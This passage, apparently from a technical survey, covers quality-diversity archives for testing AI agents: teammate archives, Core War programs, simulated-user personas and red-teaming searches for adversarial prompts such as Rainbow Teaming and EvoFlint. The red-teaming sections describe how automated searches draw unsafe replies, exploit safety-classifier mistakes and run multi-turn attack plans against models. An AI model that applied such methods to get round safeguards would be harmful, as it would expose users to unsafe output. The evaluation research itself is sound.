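The researchers expected pairs who could talk to score higher, but found no significant difference in any kitchen. The largest gap was in the forced coordination kitchen, where pairs who could talk scored 24.6 percent more on average. The kitchen had a clearer effect on how people worked. For instance, players specialized most in forced coordination.

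Srikanth and colleagues then checked whether communication changed the PLAN-QD teams in the same direction as the human teams. They measured the score, the average delay between actions, the share of work done by the player who contributed less, and how much players specialized in one kind of task. The table shows the percentage change in each measure with communication, first for humans and then for PLAN-QD.

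| Measure | Open | Ring | Hallway | Forced coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.7 / −5.0 | −4.3 / −6.9 | +1.0 / +1.6 | +24.6 / +37.2 |
| Delay | +4.7 / +1.2 | +7.4 / −3.6 | −6.6 / +4.1 | −20.7 / −2.0 |
| Smaller contribution | −3.8 / −2.3 | +7.7 / +9.3 | +8.4 / +1.0 | +19.8 / +8.2 |
| Specialization | +4.2 / +2.4 | −7.3 / +4.2 | −1.8 / +0.7 | +9.4 / +8.9 |

The direction matched in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The paper reports p = .038, which is the probability of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses of a fair coin. A two-sided test, which would also count 12 or more mismatches, would give p = .077.

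These comparisons are not independent like coin tosses, because the four measures in each kitchen come from the same games. A team that wastes less time between actions will usually also score more, so if one of these measures matches by luck, the other is likely to match too. The 12 matches are therefore weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be. The test also ignores the size of each change. In forced coordination, the delay fell by 20.7 percent for humans and 2.0 percent for PLAN-QD, which counts as a full match. In the hallway, the human score rose by only 1 percent, which could easily be chance, so matching its direction means little.

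The results for forced coordination are the most convincing, because all four measures moved in the same direction and most of the human changes were large. But overall, the study offers only weak evidence that the generated teams respond to communication as people do.

Srikanth and colleagues were studying teamwork and did not use the archive to test a separate agent. An evaluator could do so by having the tested agent play Alice and keeping Bob's prompt. The evaluator would first need to measure Bob's behavior with a panel of probe partners, because Bob may have served no dishes only because Alice served them all.

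### Strategies written as code

PLAN-QD is expensive to run because it queries a language model for every decision. A language model can instead write a program that plays the game without further queries. Srikanth and colleagues mention this option but consider it an open problem to give such programs a personality and a way of communicating.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had language models write programs for Car Tag, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower, more agile opponent. One of their methods, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps an archive of pursuers and another of evaders. It first appeared in a 2024 paper of the same name. To create a pursuer, the algorithm prompts the model with an existing pursuer and evader, the result of a match between them, some similar pursuers, and an instruction to write something new and interesting.

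The archives have no grid. A second model converts the text of each program into 64 numbers, which the algorithm uses to find the most similar programs in the archive. The language model then judges whether the new program is really different from these. If it is, the program enters the archive. Otherwise it competes with the most similar program, and the archive keeps the better player.

The designer therefore does not have to choose descriptors, but the model compares the programs' text rather than their behavior in play. Two bargaining programs might be identical except that one accepts any offer above 0.2 and the other accepts only those above 0.8. Their text is almost the same, so the algorithm may keep only one, although an agent would need to treat them very differently. Conversely, if one program calculates its moves with a formula and another looks up the same moves in a table, both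 could enter the archive, though the second would add no variety to a test.

Each method in the study produced 250 programs per side. The pursuers and evaders from Quality-Diversity Self-Play used many techniques, including tree search and statistical prediction of the opponent's path, and selected recordings show clearly different chases. The method also had the highest QD-score, but Dharna and colleagues calculated the score on a map of program text, so it does not measure how differently the programs play.

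*Quality-Diversity Self-Play* (2025) claims in its abstract that the method finds better strategies than searching only for quality or only for novelty, but the paper's evidence is weaker than that. In a tournament of each method's best programs, it was the only method with strong players on both sides, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even a model that was given no results from earlier games wrote good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that models have already learned many pursuit algorithms from textbooks and public code. They also tested the approach on a text game in which one side tries to extract a password from a language model.

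*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual grid. It evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated computer memory and compete to make each other crash. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and rewrites the programs. The descriptors are how many parallel processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses, both measured during play.

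A program gains fitness by surviving and by outlasting others. In a fight between $N$ programs over $T$ time steps, the programs still running at each step share $N/T$ points equally. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, the survivor earns 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

The algorithm runs a new MAP-Elites search in each round and makes the fittest program the champion. Later rounds search for programs that beat the earlier champions. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that all candidates competed for one place, the search found significantly weaker programs. Keeping varied elites therefore helped, even though each round produced only one champion.

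Searching against a single opponent produced narrow specialists. The researchers ran one such search against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3 percent of these opponents, but a single one did so against only 27.9 percent on average. An evaluator would need to use many of them, or run more rounds to get programs that each do well against a wider range of opponents.

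However, running more rounds had the drawback of making champions from different runs more alike in their scores against opponents. Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs from different programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied with more of these opponents, and the text of their code remained as varied as before. The convergence in scores was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs.

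Varied code is therefore a poor guide to variety in play. If an evaluator repeats such a search to get a fresh test pool, the new champions' code may look unfamiliar, but they may challenge the tested agent in much the same way. The evaluator can also choose partners from the archive that each round produces, which is sorted by measured behavior.

### Gaps left by the rewriting model

A language model tends to write programs or describe people in some ways more than others. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) argue in *DEI* that these tendencies come from the model's training data, its design and the training that shapes how it responds to users. They claim that whatever a single model never produces becomes a permanent gap in the archive.

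Two researchers at Gensyn tried to reduce such gaps by running the Core War search with several models at once. Each model has its own archive and sends its champion from each round to the others, which use it as an opponent and can store it if its cell in their archive is empty. At the end, the method merges the archives and keeps the best program for each cell. The total number of model queries was about the same in all conditions.

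| Rewriting models | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The four different models were GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Dividing the work among four copies of one model did not raise coverage, so the improvement did not come simply from having four archives. The exchange of champions also suggests that different models explore different regions. When a model received a champion, its own archive had no program in the champion's cell 42 to 48 percent of the time if the champion came from a different model, compared with 9 to 35 percent if it came from a copy of the same model.

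The QD-scores are harder to interpret because a program can earn more points in a fight with more participants, and the mixed and copied models added each other's champions to their fights. Donaghy and Rastogi do not report rescoring all the archives against the same opponents. Their paper also contradicts itself. According to the caption of one graph, the four copies kept the highest QD-score through the final round, but in the table the four different models have the highest score.

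Different opponents may also have affected coverage, because a program's memory use depends partly on how long it survives against them. Replaying every elite against the same panel of opponents would show how much of the extra variety comes from the programs themselves.

The study therefore makes it plausible that one model misses behavior that others would produce, at least within a fixed number of queries. It does not show that the gaps are permanent. To test that, the researchers would have to run one model for much longer, or many times, and check whether the same cells stay empty. They could also place programs from another model next to an empty cell to see whether the first model can then fill it.

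A short search may leave a gap only because the behavior is rare. If a model writes a kind of partner once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have about a 1 percent chance of producing one, while a million attempts would produce about 100. Building on earlier elites can improve the odds further, because the model may be much more likely to describe a partner that breaks promises when it starts from one that is mildly dishonest.

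Lasting gaps seem most likely among hostile partners. Developers train many models to avoid harmful output, and Dharna and colleagues used such models partly because they are less likely to write explicitly harmful code. But the same training may be a problem for an evaluator who needs a deceptive or threatening bargainer, because the rewriting model may keep softening the prompt. Combining several models helps only if they do not all soften prompts in this way. It would be safer to include some hostile prompts written by people at the start, and to record what behavior the search requested and what it got. If hundreds of requests for more threats never increase the number of threats, the cells may be empty because of the rewriting model or the partner model.

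Such gaps can remain even with full coverage. For example, a model might write only bargainers who apologize after breaking an agreement, while no descriptor records whether they apologize.

### Personas and simulated users

Developers often test customer-service agents with simulated users, language models that play the customer. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) notes that these simulated users can be too cooperative and too similar to one another, so an agent's results may not reflect how it does with real people. Several studies from 2026 vary the user's or partner's persona, a written description of who they are and how they behave.

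The simplest approach is to write the personas in advance. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tests an Overcooked agent with language-model partners that have fixed personalities, such as an agreeable one. At every time step, the language model chooses one basic action, such as moving north. These partners are meant to show whether the agent can cope with teammates unlike the trained ones it already knows, not to play especially well.

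In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a generator writes the personas. For one online shopping task, the original benchmark describes the customer only as shy and rigid. The generator turns him into an anxious commuter who types with one hand on a crowded train. It also labels him on several named axes, including whether he shows his emotions and whether he withholds information. An evaluator who sorted an archive by these labels would be using assigned descriptors, which the customer's behavior in the conversations might not match. It would be better to count how often the simulated customer actually withholds something the agent needs.

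*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses* searches for personas that make a particular agent fail. Its method, TIPER, also checks that the task remained intact in the resulting conversations. Without this check, the search could favor a customer who asks for an exchange but never says what he wants to exchange, so that every agent would fail. The check does not measure regret, however, because a possible task can still be too difficult for even the best agent.

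A paper in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) used quality-diversity search to generate more diverse partners for training agents in a game based on Overcooked. Agents trained with these partners did not cooperate better with strangers. This result concerns training, so such partners could still be useful in a test.

None of these studies used an archive of language-model partners to measure whether an agent has a cooperative or hostile disposition. PLAN-QD describes how teams divide their work, Core War programs have to fight, and the persona studies test how well agents perform their tasks.

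An evaluator could sort the partners in an archive by how many agreements they keep and how often they make threats, then measure how the tested agent behaves toward the partners in each cell. An agent that breaks its word only with partners that have cheated it may just be defending itself, but self-defense cannot explain why it would also cheat partners that always keep their agreements and never threaten. Partners that threaten but always keep their agreements would help show whether the agent reacts to harsh words or to actual harm. A model may rarely write prompts for such partners unasked, so the search would have to request this combination explicitly and then confirm it in the games.

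## Rainbow Teaming and archives of adversarial prompts

PLAN-QD ran every pair of prompts in the game before assigning the pair to a cell. A search over prompts can also skip that step and assign each prompt to the cell it was requested for. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) did this for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Its archive holds adversarial prompts, which are messages meant to draw an unsafe reply from the tested model. The method grew out of the search for weaknesses in the football agent TiZero. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), covers both projects and reports that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

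### A grid of named categories

The grid has two axes with ten named categories each, which makes 100 cells. One axis is the kind of risk, such as fraud or self-harm. The other is the style of the prompt, such as slang or technical terms.

Named categories have no natural order, unlike the numerical descriptors in earlier archives. A partner that demands 0.50 of a pie lies between partners that demand 0.40 and 0.60, but nothing lies between slang and technical terms. A cluster of failures in one corner of the grid may therefore only reflect how the rows were arranged. A designer who wants a finer grid has to invent new categories instead of halving the intervals, and a prompt that mixes two styles must still go into one cell.

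Each round of the search begins with a randomly chosen stored prompt and a target cell. The search favors target cells whose current prompts score poorly. A rewriting model changes the stored prompt twice, once to fit the target cell's risk and once to fit its style. The tested model replies to the result. Another language model, acting as judge, compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt, and the cell stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. If the cell is empty, the new prompt is added without a comparison.

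Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher. They also tried using scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The resulting prompts did better when evaluated with Llama Guard but worse when evaluated with GPT-4, which suggests that the search exploited the classifier's mistakes.

In 2,000 rounds against models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, the search built archives in which about 90% or more of the prompts drew an unsafe reply. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these success rates are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons with simpler methods are more useful because they include the one that PLAN-QD lacked. One baseline gave the rewriting model the same categories but ignored the stored prompts, and another rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Rainbow Teaming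 outperformed both, so building on earlier prompts and moving them between cells both helped.

The researchers also trained a Llama 2 model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. On 300 prompts from three other archives, the attack success rate fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. A new search against the retrained model still reached 39 percent. An evaluator who had tested the model only on the old archives would have greatly overestimated its resistance.

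### What a full grid shows

Let $x'$ be a new prompt and $z'$ the cell for which the search requested it. The two ways of choosing its cell $c$ are

$$\text{measured: } c = g(b(x')), \qquad \text{assigned: } c = z'.$$

Rainbow Teaming places each prompt in the cell it was written to fill. If the rewriting model is told to use slang and returns plain English, the prompt still competes for the slang cell. A full grid therefore shows that the search tried every combination of labels and that any prompt that replaced another won its comparison, but the prompts may differ much less than their labels do.

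Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for fixing a prompt's cell in advance: it avoids classifier mistakes, helps keep the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories, and lets the search focus on cells that don't already hold effective prompts. The last two are good reasons to request a particular cell, but the search could do that and still classify the prompt afterwards. The rewriting model also makes mistakes, and without a classifier nobody counts them.

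Competition may even favor prompts that don't match their label. The judge compares the two replies without the prompts, so it cannot penalize a prompt for using the wrong style. A candidate that lacks the requested style wins the cell if it draws a more harmful reply than one that has it.

The method partly guards against this. The rewriting model receives handwritten examples for each style, which should make it more likely to follow the request. A filter also rejects any new prompt whose wording is too similar to its parent's. At the setting the researchers used, it rejected about 24 percent of candidates.

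An experiment without the filter shows why it is needed. The researchers measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises as the prompts in a set share more of their wording. Removing the filter raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79 and the success rate from 92 to 99 percent. Without the filter, the search reused highly effective prompts in many cells, all of which counted as filled.

However, the filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two prompts descended from the same parent could both differ from it and still be almost identical to each other.

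The evaluation stage adds a further check for the risk axis, but not for the style axis. Llama Guard counts a prompt as successful only if the reply falls under the risk named by the prompt's cell. About 95 percent of the prompts for the smallest Llama 2 model passed, so the risk labels mostly fit the replies. But the categories overlap, so a reply about a fraud scheme could pass as both fraud and criminal planning.

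### What an independent classifier would add

Suppose an archive has four cells for the style of a bargaining message, and all four are full. A classifier that was not used in the search could classify each prompt by style without access to its label.

| Assigned style | Archive 1: style found | Archive 2: style found |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Flattering | Flattering |
| Threatening | Stubborn | Deceptive |
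| Stubborn | Stubborn | Stubborn |
| Deceptive | Flattering | Threatening |

Half of the labels in each archive are correct. The first archive contains only two of the four styles, so its measured coverage is 50 percent. The second contains all four and only needs relabeling. An evaluator should therefore report both the share of correct labels and the measured coverage.

Classifier errors lower both figures. Suppose each of 100 prompts belongs in a different one of 100 cells, and the classifier has an 80 percent chance of placing each prompt correctly. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other cells, measured coverage will be about 84 percent, although true coverage is 100 percent. Finding the classifier's error rate requires labeling a sample by hand. Even on the simpler question of whether a reply was unsafe, human annotators in the Rainbow Teaming study agreed only 83 percent of the time.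 In a separate test on cybersecurity, the automated check classified every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts judged 80 to 94 percent successful, depending on the tested model.

### Several prompts per cell

Samvelyan and colleagues say their archive is limited because people set the categories in advance and the size of the grid caps the number of prompts. They suggest that later methods could discover categories automatically, add more of them, or store several prompts in each cell.

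Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, chose to store several. The categories stay fixed, and the search still assigns each prompt to a cell in advance. But a new prompt no longer has to defeat an occupant. It joins the set $G[z']$ of prompts in its cell if its score passes a threshold:

$$G[z'] \leftarrow G[z'] \cup \{x' : f(x') > 0.6\}.$$

The score $f(x')$ is the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the tested model's reply is unsafe. Scoring each prompt separately makes the larger archive practical. Comparing 20 new prompts with 100 prompts already in a cell would take 2,000 comparisons, while scoring the new prompts takes 20 evaluations. In the experiments with one tested model, the archives held an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

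If an archive of test partners allows several partners per cell, one cell could keep both a partner that honors agreements and one that breaks them, but it could also keep a hundred near-copies of the first. RainbowPlus removes candidate prompts with similar wording before scoring the rest, but it does not require a new prompt to work differently from those already in the cell.

Dang and colleagues measure diversity as 1 minus Self-BLEU, based on single words, and report a score of about 0.84, close to that of Rainbow Teaming. Because this measure takes so long to compute, they applied it only to the highest-scoring prompt in each cell of their archive. The score therefore describes about 100 prompts, and the variety of the other 10,000 is unknown. It could be the same even if each cell held a hundred variations on one sentence.

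Messages with different wording can express the same behavior, just as programs with different text can. For example, "I will walk away unless you accept" and "Take it or the deal is off" are the same threat.

Returning to individual scores also brings back the risk that the search exploits its classifier's mistakes. Dang and colleagues evaluated the finished prompts with a different model from the one that guided the search, but both were versions of Llama Guard 3 and may well make some of the same mistakes.

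### Placing prompts by what they turn out to be

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), classifiers assign each prompt to a cell after it is generated. Llama Guard identifies the risk from the tested model's reply, and a general language model identifies the style from the prompt. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risks and 11 styles. During the search, each cell holds several prompts, and once it is full, a new prompt must beat the lowest-scoring one to replace it. The final results use only the best prompt in each cell.

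Wang and colleagues object to measures of wording and sentence similarity because these can miss whether attacks differ in kind. They used the measured grid to compare their method with others, including Rainbow Teaming. The table also gives their method's QD-score, out of a possible 154, after a different language model relabeled the styles.

| Tested model | Coverage: Rainbow Teaming | Coverage: new method | QD-score: original classifier | QD-score: second classifier |
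|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 96% | 102.2 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 98% | 93.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 98% | 130.2 | 117.4 |

By this measure, Rainbow Teaming left between a third and three-fifths of the cells empty. Since it can store a prompt in any empty cell it targets, many of its prompts probably did not match their labels. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it gives only the measured coverage, not how many cells Rainbow Teaming had filled according to its own labels.

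The new method also had an advantage on this grid. It trains several models to write prompts and rewards them for matching the requested risk and style, according to the same classifiers that later determine coverage. The second classifier was not used in that training, so its results are better evidence. Using it lowered the QD-score by between 2 and 10 percent, and the new method still beat the two other ways of training prompt writers that the researchers checked. They did not repeat this check for Rainbow Teaming, and they used the second classifier to relabel only the styles, not the risks.

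People still had to choose the 14 risks and 11 styles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set could change the scores, but they leave a systematic study to future work. The classifier must also pick one style from the list, so it assigns any prompt in an unlisted style to one of the listed ones.

The classifier places a prompt on the risk axis by reading the tested model's reply, so the same prompt could fall into different cells for different models. If the model refuses, there may be no harm to classify, and the cell means little. To compare models on one archive, an evaluator would first need to fix each prompt's cell, for example from the replies of a reference model.

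### Adversaries that hold a conversation

A single prompt is complete before the tested model replies, but a conversation partner chooses each message after reading the last reply, so a label assigned in advance cannot determine what the partner will do. Suppose a bargaining partner is instructed to make up to ten requests and to threaten to leave after each refusal. A tested agent that agrees at once receives no threats, one that refuses twice receives two, and one that refuses every time receives ten. If the archive lists this partner as "threatening", an evaluator might conclude that the first agent stayed calm under threats it never received.

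An archive's labels can misdescribe how a model was tested. Mitra (2026) acknowledges in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* that the candidates labeled "multi-turn" in that archive sent the tested model only one message.

Two archives from 2026 come closer to testing interactive agents. In *T-MAP* (2026), the adversary still sends a single prompt, but the tested agent then acts over many steps with tools such as email or a file system. The grid crosses eight risks with eight styles, and the search again assigns each prompt's cell in advance. Each cell stores the prompt and a full record of what the agent did. A judge reads this record and rates the outcome on a four-level scale, from refusal to fully completed harm.

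Storing the agent's actions lets researchers check the labels against its behavior. On average across five sets of tools, about 37 of the 64 cells reached the highest level, but there were only about 22 different successful sequences of tool calls, so many cells with different labels led the agent through the same steps. Agents can do different kinds of harm with the same tools in the same order, so 22 is not an exact count of distinct failures. *T-MAP* cautions that coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity".

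Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues at the company Reinforce Labs (2026) describe *EvoFlint* as the first quality-diversity search for red-teaming over several turns. It builds an archive of conversational adversaries, each defined by a plan with ordered phases. Each phase has an objective and a maximum number of turns, and an attacking model improvises the messages. Fitness depends on how often the plan leads to a violation and how severe the worst reply was. A plan that makes some progress before the tested model refuses therefore ranks above one that makes none.

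The outer grid has one axis, divided into six kinds of risk. Each cell holds up to 15 plans, selected by Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition. Novelty is the distance between numerical encodings of the plans' written descriptions, so the search doesn't need a fixed list of styles. After five generations against GPT-4o, the archive contained 39 plans.

The risk labels are more reliable than the styles in Rainbow Teaming because they are based on the kind of harmful request each plan is tried on. Qiao and colleagues could therefore break results down by risk. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the plans succeeded in 36 percent of cases overall, but in none for one risk and in 91 percent for another. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training explains the zero, but say a longer search might still find a plan that works.

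Within a cell, the archive varies the descriptions of plans, which may not vary the conversations. Qiao and colleagues point out that one plan can lead to quite different conversations, and they count this as a source of variety. A conversation also ends after three refusals in a row. If a plan opens politely and turns hostile only in its fourth phase, a tested model that refuses from the start will end the conversation before the hostile phase, but the plan's description will still differ from that of a plan that is polite throughout.

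Neither archive sorts adversaries by what they did in the conversation. Qiao and colleagues mention that a designer could add traits to the descriptor, such as the number of turns. The transcript already contains that number, and it would also show which phases took place and how many threats the adversary made.

A panel of probe agents for these measurements could include one that always refuses, one that agrees at once and one that gives in at the second request. Running each of 39 plans three times with each of these three probes would take 351 conversations.

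## Checking an archive and reporting results from it

One archive can have several correct coverage figures, depending on which cells are counted in the total. Suppose a search for bargaining partners fills 240 cells of a 400-cell grid. The designer can show that 80 of the 400 cells combine values that no partner could have. This search and earlier ones on the same grid have together filled 250 different cells. The archive then covers 60% of all cells, 75% of the cells not ruled out, and 96% of the cells that any of these searches has filled.

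| What coverage divides by | Cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 400 | 60% |
| Cells that a partner could fill | 320 | 75% |
| Cells that any search has filled so far | 250 | 96% |

The first figure is the easiest to calculate, but it counts impossible cells as failures. The second, which Mouret and Clune use, is the most informative, but it requires knowing which cells are possible, and designers rarely do. The third uses past results instead. Mouret and Clune have a similar measure, which compares each elite with the best known candidate for its cell and leaves out cells that no run of any algorithm has filled.

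Coverage of 96 percent may only mean that all the searches missed the same partners. If a new method raised the total from 250 cells to 300, this archive's coverage would fall to 80 percent even though the archive hadn't changed. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "coverage" for the number of filled cells, which is worth reporting next to any percentage.

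Coverage also depends on the length of the search. In the walking-robot study by Cully and colleagues, MAP-Elites had filled 68 percent of the grid after one million evaluations and 83 percent after 20 million. Random sampling had filled 38 and 55 percent at the same points. Coverage of 55 percent on that grid was therefore no evidence of a good search. A report should include a simple baseline with the same number of evaluations.

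An evaluator who doubts that an empty cell is impossible to fill can try to write a partner for it by hand. A single success shows that the cell can be filled, though a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it can't.

### Figures from different grids

Suppose the demands of 20 bargaining partners are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each partner has a fitness of 5. On a grid of 10 cells, they fill every cell. Only one partner per cell counts, so the QD-score is 50. On a grid of 40 cells, they fill half the cells and the QD-score is 100. The coarser grid therefore gives higher coverage but a lower QD-score for the same partners.

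To compare two archives, an evaluator should sort the solutions from both into one common grid. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) does this for archives whose cells have different shapes. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues place the centers of the common grid's cells at random so that the grid does not favor methods that searched on a similar one. *Vector Quantized-Elites* learns its own descriptors but measures coverage on a hand-coded grid.

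Using a common grid cannot recover partners that a search has already discarded. A search that used the 10-cell grid kept only 10 of the 20 bargainers, so it can fill at most 10 of the common grid's 40 cells.

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* also uses a measure that needs no grid, the Vendi Score. It estimates how many different behaviors a set contains. The calculation starts with a table of how similar each pair of candidates is, from 0 to 1, and divides it by the number of candidates. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the result, the score is

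$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Ten identical partners score 1, and ten partners with nothing in common score 10. Two groups of five score 2 if the partners are identical within each group and have nothing in common across groups. Someone still has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the score covers only the descriptors in the table.

QD-scores can also differ in how they scale fitness. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms* subtracts the lowest fitness from each value and divides by the range. If the lowest and highest fitness come from the archive itself, finding a better partner can lower the score. Three bargainers with fitness 5, 6 and 8 get scaled values of 0, 0.33 and 1, which add up to 1.33. Adding a fourth with fitness 20 changes the values to 0, 0.07, 0.20 and 1, which add up to 1.27. All the archives in a comparison must therefore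 use the same scale.

In contests, weak opponents can inflate the results even with a common grid and scale, so Anne and colleagues calculate their six measures from a shared tournament.

### Lucky elites

A cell keeps the candidate with the best measured score, which may simply have been the luckiest. Suppose 50 equally good Hanabi agents compete for a cell, and each plays 100 games. As in the Hanabi study, each average then has a standard error of about 0.27 points. If the errors are roughly normal, the highest of 50 averages lies about 2.25 standard errors above the true value:

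$$2.25 \times 0.27 \approx 0.6 \text{ points}.$$

Picking the highest of the 50 measurements introduces bias, even though each measurement is unbiased by itself. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of games.

| Equally good candidates | Excess with 25 games each | With 100 games | With 400 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
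| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

A longer search can therefore seem to improve an archive without finding better partners. If each candidate plays 100 games, going from 50 to 1,000 candidates per cell raises the best measured score by about 0.27 points through luck alone. Across 310 filled cells, an excess of 0.6 points per cell would add almost 190 points to the QD-score. Real candidates are not equally good, and the bias is smaller if one is clearly better than the rest.

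The simplest remedy is to rescore every elite on new games after the search, as Canaan and colleagues did with 1,000 games each. Any luck in the games that earned an elite its cell has no effect on the new games, so their average is unbiased. An evaluator should report only this average, because including the games from the search would bring back some of the luck.

Fresh games correct an archived candidate's score but do not recover a better candidate that lost its place to a lucky one. Playing more games during the search makes such losses rarer, but halving the standard error of a score takes four times as many games.

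Archives of failures have the same problem. Suppose the regret measured in a single game has a standard deviation of 1, and the search averages four games per situation. Among 50 situations in which the tested agent's true regret is zero, the highest measured regret will be about 1.1. An archive could therefore appear full of serious failures even if the agent has none. Replaying each stored situation with new random seeds would show which failures are real.

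### Partners in the wrong cell

Noise also affects descriptors. For example, a search might describe bargainers by the share of agreements they keep, with that scale divided into 20 intervals. If the search observes 20 agreements from a bargainer that keeps 70 percent of them, the bargainer has about a 20 percent chance of being placed in its true cell. With 400 agreements, the chance is about 64 percent. These figures assume normal errors and average over possible positions within the cell. Adding a second, equally noisy descriptor would reduce the chances to about 4 and 41 percent.

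These errors do not cancel out, because a candidate placed in the wrong cell may score higher than the candidates that belong there. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor records it as walking on three. Real three-legged gaits are slower and cannot replace the misplaced one, so the archive contains no real three-legged gait.

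In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added random noise to fitness and descriptors in three tasks, using grids of about 10,000 cells. With one evaluation per candidate, fewer than 20 percent of the elites in the MAP-Elites archive were in the correct cell.

Erratic candidates have an advantage under these conditions because their measured behavior varies widely, which gives them a chance to enter many cells. An archive may therefore contain several copies of one unpredictable partner, each listed under a different behavior.

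To find such errors, Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, build what they call a corrected archive. They evaluate each elite another 512 times, take the median fitness and descriptor, and sort the elites into an empty grid by these values. If two now belong in the same cell, the fitter one keeps it. Here is how this might look for five bargainers:

| Cell in the original archive | Original fitness | New demand | New fitness | Result |
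|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 5.1 | 0.17 | 4.8 | Stays |
| 0.2–0.4 | 6.3 | 0.33 | 6.0 | Stays |
| 0.4–0.6 | 7.2 | 0.55 | 6.9 | Stays |
| 0.6–0.8 | 7.9 | 0.57 | 6.5 | Moves to 0.4–0.6 and loses to the elite there |
| 0.8–1.0 | 4.5 | 0.84 | 3.8 | Stays |

Coverage drops from 100 to 80 percent, and the QD-score drops from 31.0 to 21.5. Flageat and Cully call the relative drop in QD-score the QD-score loss, which here is $(31.0 - 21.5)/31.0$, or about 31 percent. The partner that had looked best was in the wrong cell, and its score was inflated by luck. An evaluator could still use it in the test pool, listed under its real demand.

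A median can hide rare behavior, even over 512 games as in PLAN-QD, so the spread of results matters too. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) proposes measuring how likely an elite is to land in the cell of its average descriptor when evaluated again. A partner that lands there in nine of ten evaluations fairly represents its cell, but two of ten is too few.

Running 512 repetitions is usually impractical with language-model partners. In the cooking game that Srikanth and colleagues used, it would take at least 77,000 model queries for one pair of prompts, about as many as an entire PLAN-QD search. A smaller grid with wider intervals is more realistic.

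### Search methods for noisy games

A search can also deal with noise as it runs, for example by evaluating every new candidate several times. This worked surprisingly badly in Flageat and Cully's 2023 comparison, which tested seven methods on an arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Each method had the same number of evaluations per round. With the smallest budget, repeated evaluation did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. On the six-legged robot and the ant, it did no better than MAP-Elites.

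Flageat and Cully suspect that repeated evaluation removes fragile candidates too early. A robot that has barely learned to walk may succeed only once in several attempts, but its descendants could become reliable. Repeated evaluation could also remove a bargainer whose strategy is promising but still clumsy.

Other methods admit uncertain candidates and may remove them later. Deep-Grid, the method from the 2020 paper, keeps many candidates in each cell. Every newcomer enters, and once the cell is full it replaces a random occupant, so a lucky candidate cannot stay indefinitely. Candidates whose offspring reliably land in the same cell gradually fill it. In the 2020 tests, Deep-Grid placed about 80 percent of its cells correctly. In the 2023 tests, it was the best method on three of the four tasks but struggled with the ant, the hardest task, where methods that re-evaluated the whole archive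 every round did much better.

Adaptive sampling, introduced by Justesen and colleagues in 2019, concentrates evaluations on strong candidates. A new candidate must receive as many evaluations as the current elite before it can replace that elite, and an elite that wins the comparison gets another evaluation. In Flageat and Cully's 2020 tests, a version that left elites in the wrong cells did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites because its extra evaluations protected them from replacement. A version that moved them to the right cells did much better.

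Extract-ME (Flageat et al., 2025) uses a quarter of its evaluations to retest candidates already in the archive. It removes them, evaluates them again, and returns each to the cell indicated by its combined results. Each cell also holds up to seven reserve candidates that can fill a gap. Over ten runs per task, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method on every task and beat all existing methods on the ant task.

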